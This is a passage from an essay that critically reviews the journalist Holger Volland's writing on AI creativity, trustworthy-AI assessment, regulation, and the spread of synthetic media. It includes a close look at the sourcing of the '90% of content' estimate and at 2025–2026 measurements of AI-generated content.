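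The study he cites is itself evidence against his view of originality. In Elgammal's system, one neural network generates pictures from random numbers, and a second estimates whether each picture is art and which of 25 styles it belongs to. The first network scores highest when the second classifies its picture as art but gives every style the same probability, one in 25. This rewards departures from known styles. When the researchers removed the reward, the system produced recognisable portraits and landscapes. Art history students compared pictures from the two versions and chose the one made with the reward as more novel 59% of the time. That lead is modest, and novel pictures are not necessarily brilliant, but the system was not simply imitating one master.

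Mathematics provided much stronger evidence in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomials can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

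These results do not directly refute Volland's sentence, because he was writing about art, where no proof can settle whether an idea is good. But they undermine his reason for it, which was that unusual ideas had to be individual ones, rooted in a particular life. The Jacobian counterexample was an unusual idea that did not depend on anyone's childhood or travels. Volland could reply that the systems of 2026 are no longer the weak AI he had in mind, and each does cover far more than a single field. But he defines strong AI as having the full range of human abilities, and a machine can produce an original idea long before it has all of them.

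Volland's point about personal experience is stronger. A program could easily write a moving page about a boy in his mother's bookshop, but it would not be writing from memory. Whether that makes the page worse depends on what the reader wants from it. The lack of real experience matters a great deal in a memoir, but hardly at all in background music for a shop. Strong AI would not necessarily change this, because a machine could match every human ability and still never have had a childhood.

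Intention is harder to judge from the outside. In a third experiment, 21 people rated how far they agreed that a picture looked "composed very intentionally". The researchers expected the human works to score higher, but *CAN* reports averages of 3.3 out of 5 for the AI pictures, 2.8 for the Abstract Expressionists and 2.5 for the Art Basel works. It cautions that the meaning and statistical significance of such differences are debatable. Viewers evidently saw intention in pictures from a system that, by its makers' account, had no information about subject matter. Volland had the same impression in front of the computer-made Rembrandt, so he had good reason not to treat the look of a work as evidence of what its maker intended.

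## Later books, interviews and talks, 2021 to 2026

Volland's second book, *Die Zukunft ist smart. Du auch?* ("The Future Is Smart. Are You?"), came out in 2021 with Mosaik, an imprint of Goldmann. It moves from AI to everyday digital life and answers 100 questions for people who use Google Maps and order pizza through Alexa. According to a description published in 2023 by Eyes & Ears of Europe, an association for media design and marketing, experts tell these people contradictory things. Some say that digital technology will help against disease, hunger and the climate crisis, while others warn of "digital dementia" and of companies that spy on and manipulate their customers.

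The description includes a few of the questions but none of the answers. One question is how to get out of a filter bubble, in which people see only posts and news that match their views. The description quotes Volland as saying, "It's time for us humans to conquer everyday digital life". In 2018 he had also wanted political control, but the description mentions only what individuals can do, and a user acting alone has little power over what a company collects.

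### A procedure for judging AI systems

By July 2021 Volland belonged to Z-Inspection, an international network founded by Roberto Zicari that has a procedure for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. His first book had lacked a practical test of this kind. According to Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, the network has over 100 experts and more than 80 affiliated institutions and laboratories in 40 countries.

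The network works from ethics guidelines that an expert group of the European Commission published in 2019. These rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They also set seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. Because the guidelines are general, each team has to work out what fairness, for example, means for the system in front of it. It does so in three phases:

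1. **Set up.** The organisers check for conflicts of interest, bring together ethicists, lawyers, engineers and specialists in the field, and decide what the assessment will cover.
2. **Assess.** The team works through scenarios of people using the system and lists the problems in its own words. It then matches each problem to the European principles and requirements, and checks claims about the system against evidence.
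3. **Resolve.** The team makes recommendations and, where necessary, keeps monitoring the system after its launch.

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), which Volland wrote with Zicari, Brusseau and 37 others, describes the assessment of a system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and helps dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. Dispatchers had missed about a quarter of those that happened outside hospital. The city began using the system in autumn 2020, before the team had finished its assessment. One lesson the team drew was that independent experts should be able to assess such a system before anyone deploys it.

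A later assessment in the Dutch province of Friesland took place before the software was deployed. The software reads satellite images to map invasive grasses in nature reserves. It was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for maps made by people, but the technical experts judged that it was not ready because the training data were too limited and checks on the ground took place only once every 12 years. Another group of experts found that the software was a black box, a complaint Volland had made about learning programs in 2018.

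The Copenhagen paper lists Volland as the network's Head of Community and Communications. It credits all 40 authors with its conception, design and final approval, and the only other task it credits to Volland is editing. He did not lead any of the four working groups that sorted the ethical problems. His membership is therefore good evidence of a commitment to trustworthy AI, but not of experience in auditing software. Later biographies call him an active member and mention no office.

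Zicari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make an organisation follow the procedure's recommendations. They add that participants volunteer and so tend to be open to change. But a company with something to hide can choose not to take part.

### Regulation and the publishing trade in February 2024

Volland also wanted regulation. In his February 2024 interview, before an online discussion with Sara Lloyd of the publisher Pan Macmillan, Frankfurter Buchmesse asked him whether it was right to think about AI mainly in terms of risk. He said many risks hardly matter to technology companies at first, so authors, users and society need a counterweight to protect them. But he also wanted politicians to think more positively, promote European AI development and educate people about AI.

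This was more specific than his position in 2018, though he still didn't say which rules he wanted. He mentioned only one law, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which deals with competition on large online platforms. He may have meant the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and came into force later that year.

Volland said the fiercest arguments in publishing were about AI companies training their systems on copyrighted books, and about fake books sold under the names of real authors. He found works that AI creates on its own the most exciting topic, but said they "play virtually no economic role". He saw the important changes for the industry happening in the background, where semi-automated translation, summaries and text editing were becoming much faster, and even small publishers could afford them.

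In 2018 Volland's argument centred on machines that compose or paint by themselves, but by 2024 he was describing AI as an assistant. He gave no figures for the savings and did not discuss how faster translation would affect translators' fees, which many translators would have asked about first.

### The number that started *Overload*

*Overload*, published three months later, is much more dramatic. Its subtitle is "The AI media flood is coming. What is still real, what is fake?" BookBeat's *Die KI-Medienflut kommt. Was ist noch echt, was Fake?* shows that the 128-page book appeared under the label "brand eins books". Volland was running brand eins at the time. Rowohlt published the book, and a brand eins company holds the copyright. Gabriele Fischer, who also edits the magazine, edited it, so Volland's own company was closely involved in judging his manuscript.

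The book's German description gives an estimate that over 90% of content will be synthetic by 2026, meaning produced with the help of AI. In Rowohlt's English version, the figure is "well over 90%".

Volland begins *Overload* by questioning that number. He had read in a report by the Norwegian Consumer Council that, according to the police agency Europol, about 90% of online content could be AI-generated by 2026. He then found the figure in the New York Times, Nature and a briefing for the European Parliament. Nature's reference led him to an academic paper and from there to a report for a European police technology network, which attributed the figure to unnamed "experts" without giving a source. The other references led back to Europol.

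Europol had taken the figure from Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes*. Schick had interviewed the founder of Synthesia, a start-up that makes its money from synthetic media. He believed synthetic video might account for up to 90% of all video within three to five years.

Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) supports Volland. Its sentence on the 90% begins "Experts estimate", but the footnote cites only Schick's book. The figure began as one businessman's guess about video, for a date between 2023 and 2025. In the report it is presented as an expert estimate for everything online, and the date is 2026. Europol kept 90% as an upper limit ("as much as 90%"), but the book's English description puts the figure above 90%.

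Volland asks why anyone should write a book about the subject when the only source is so weak. He answers partly that the figure may be too low, relying on an expert at the Copenhagen Institute for Future Studies who would have bet on 99% to 99.9% at some point between 2025 and 2030 if language models became widely available. This is also one person's guess, and Volland does not test it as he tested the first.

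In his other, better answer, he expected the synthetic share to vary greatly with the medium, the user and the situation, and to be overwhelming in some places. The book therefore covers 13 fields, including news, advertising, music, podcasts and science. Alongside its warnings, it has chapters on better education and access for all, and Rowohlt suggests in its description that a Mona Lisa presenting the evening news might not be a bad thing.

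Volland presents his search as an early sign of a time when AI makes original sources even harder to find. It is an odd example, because people at respected institutions had copied the figure from one another without checking it, and Europol published its version before ChatGPT existed.

### What researchers counted in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have counted parts of online content, but nobody has measured all of it. For text, they take pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and run them through detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) covers English-language pages of every age. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and sorts them by publication date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay,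 Pan and colleagues (2026), is the broadest count, with a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to 2026.

The streaming service Deezer gives the AI-generated share of its new tracks in its announcement *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). For video, the software company Kapwing opened new accounts on TikTok and YouTube and classified the first 500 clips that each platform showed. The Next Web reports the TikTok result in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, and The Decoder reports the YouTube result in *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*.

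| Source | What it counted | Method | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English web pages, July 2026 | 10,000 pages, one detector | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | web pages in all languages, August 2026 | two detectors, corrected for their errors | about 24% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | average of three detectors | 49.9% |
| Deezer | new music uploads at the June 2026 peak | Deezer's own detection | over 50% |
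| The Next Web | first 500 TikTok videos for a new account, May 2026 | manual review by Kapwing | 59% |
| The Decoder | first 500 YouTube Shorts for a new account | classification by Kapwing | 21% |

The text figures differ partly because the web is full of old pages. When Pew looked only at pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share rose from a tenth to more than a third. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Pew also included forums and home pages, where people are less likely to use AI than in marketing articles. It also reported on a study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford that put the share at 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025.

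Visokay's team left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and corrected for AI text that the detectors miss, which probably explains some of the gap between its result and Pew's. All of these text studies use some version of one detector, Pangram, so their counts are not fully independent. In Pew's data, the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it raises few false alarms.

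Visokay's count is the fairest test of the 90% claim for text, since it includes pages that people wrote and AI edited. The claim was far too high. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would not reach 90% before 2034. Among new articles the growth had stopped, at least by Graphite's count. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) had already compared Graphite's first study with Europol's figure that October. The Graphite study covered 65,000 web addresses, used a different detector, and also found roughly equal numbers of AI and human articles.

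The Synthesia founder was talking about video, for which the evidence is thinner. Kapwing sampled what two platforms showed newcomers, which is different from what the platforms contain. The company also sells video-editing tools, and its reviewers judged by eye what counted as "slop", or low-quality AI material. Even so, its highest figure for a whole feed was 59%.

Volland's expectation of large differences has proved much more accurate than the number on the back of his book. In the TikTok study, AI had produced 97 of 100 videos under one hashtag for children's cartoons, but under 2% of those about fitness or fashion. Visokay's team found AI text on 11.6% of web pages from the most widely linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least linked, mostly the sites of small businesses, local groups and individuals.

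The music figures also help to reconcile *Overload* with Volland's earlier statement to the Book Fair that autonomous AI works play a tiny economic role, since AI tracks can be numerous and still have few listeners. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AI tracks made up 44% of uploads but only 1% to 3% of streams, and that 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, so their share of streams might be higher on a service that does not.

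Volland's worry about trust depends less on how much content is synthetic. He writes that a single report that people can no longer believe damages their trust in all the others, and that political campaigns need only a few well-placed fakes to spread doubt. He says it makes no difference to this whether the synthetic share is 90% or "only 30". That seems right, but it makes the flood less important to his case than the title suggests. Synthetic content may also be accurate, as when a company uses AI to tidy up a correct page, and people can lie without any software. Tracing a claim to its source, as Volland did, tells a reader more about whether it is true than asking whether a machine wrote it.

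### The light bulb and the safer jobs

Volland gave his fullest account of AI and work in episode 32 of the m.next podcast, from the event agency marbet. The episode has no clear date. He discusses ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, so the episode is later than that. The agency's website lists the written summary under September 2024, so the episode may be older than *Overload* or even the Book Fair interview.

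Volland compares ChatGPT to the light bulb. Electricity already existed, he says, but the bulb let people work at night, go out in the evening and walk through safer streets. Presumably he means that AI also existed before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT gave ordinary people a use for it. He presents all his examples as benefits, though people who work night shifts might not see night work as one.

According to the summary, machines so far only imitate human creativity, because they lack the drive to be original and other human urges, such as the pleasure of destroying things. But Volland is willing to call the result creative when people and machines work together. In 2019 he had written that machine art would "always" lack brilliant ideas. The quotation in the podcast's headline, that humans are "still" more creative than AI, is more cautious. The argument about drive does not account for programs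 such as Elgammal's picture generator, which departed from known styles without wanting anything.

Volland also now uses the term "data-processing systems" instead of "artificial intelligences", the term he used in 2018, and stresses that he chose the words deliberately. He expects these systems to help people interpret the world and do their jobs better, and is most confident of this in medicine. He does not think they will take over human work completely.

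The summary predicts that AI will take over parts of office and knowledge work. It describes jobs as probably safer if they require empathy and spontaneity and involve unclear data, and as less safe if they involve repetitive tasks and plenty of data. Volland's examples from publishing suggest that the amount of data matters more than the repetition. Every novel poses different problems for a translator, but software can learn from enormous numbers of translated texts.

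### Automated expertise in 2026

Few public statements by Volland from 2025 or 2026 are easy to find. On 11 June 2026 he gave a talk at Freelance Unlocked titled "Digitalisierung ist kein Ego-Shooter" ("Digitisation is not a first-person shooter"). According to the abstract, digitisation needed a world full of experts, and technology is now automating that expertise "faster than we thought".

This goes further than the podcast, where the jobs at risk were the repetitive ones. The two views are compatible, because an expert's work can be varied and difficult and still leave behind plenty of data, but freelancers who sell specialist knowledge would find the 2026 view much more worrying. The advice also differs. In the podcast, qualities such as empathy made workers safer. In 2026 the answer to what technology cannot replicate is the "unexpected collision of different perspectives", and according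 to the abstract, networks and collaboration are the competitive advantage "for us all".

The abstract doesn't explain why software could not bring perspectives together. A language model is trained on texts from many fields, and a user can ask it to analyze a problem as a lawyer, an engineer or a novelist would. Working with other people may still be worth more because, for instance, they have contacts, take responsibility and know things that nobody has written down. Volland also had a professional interest in the answer. He was speaking to freelancers at an event where they could meet one another, and networking was part of brand eins' plans.
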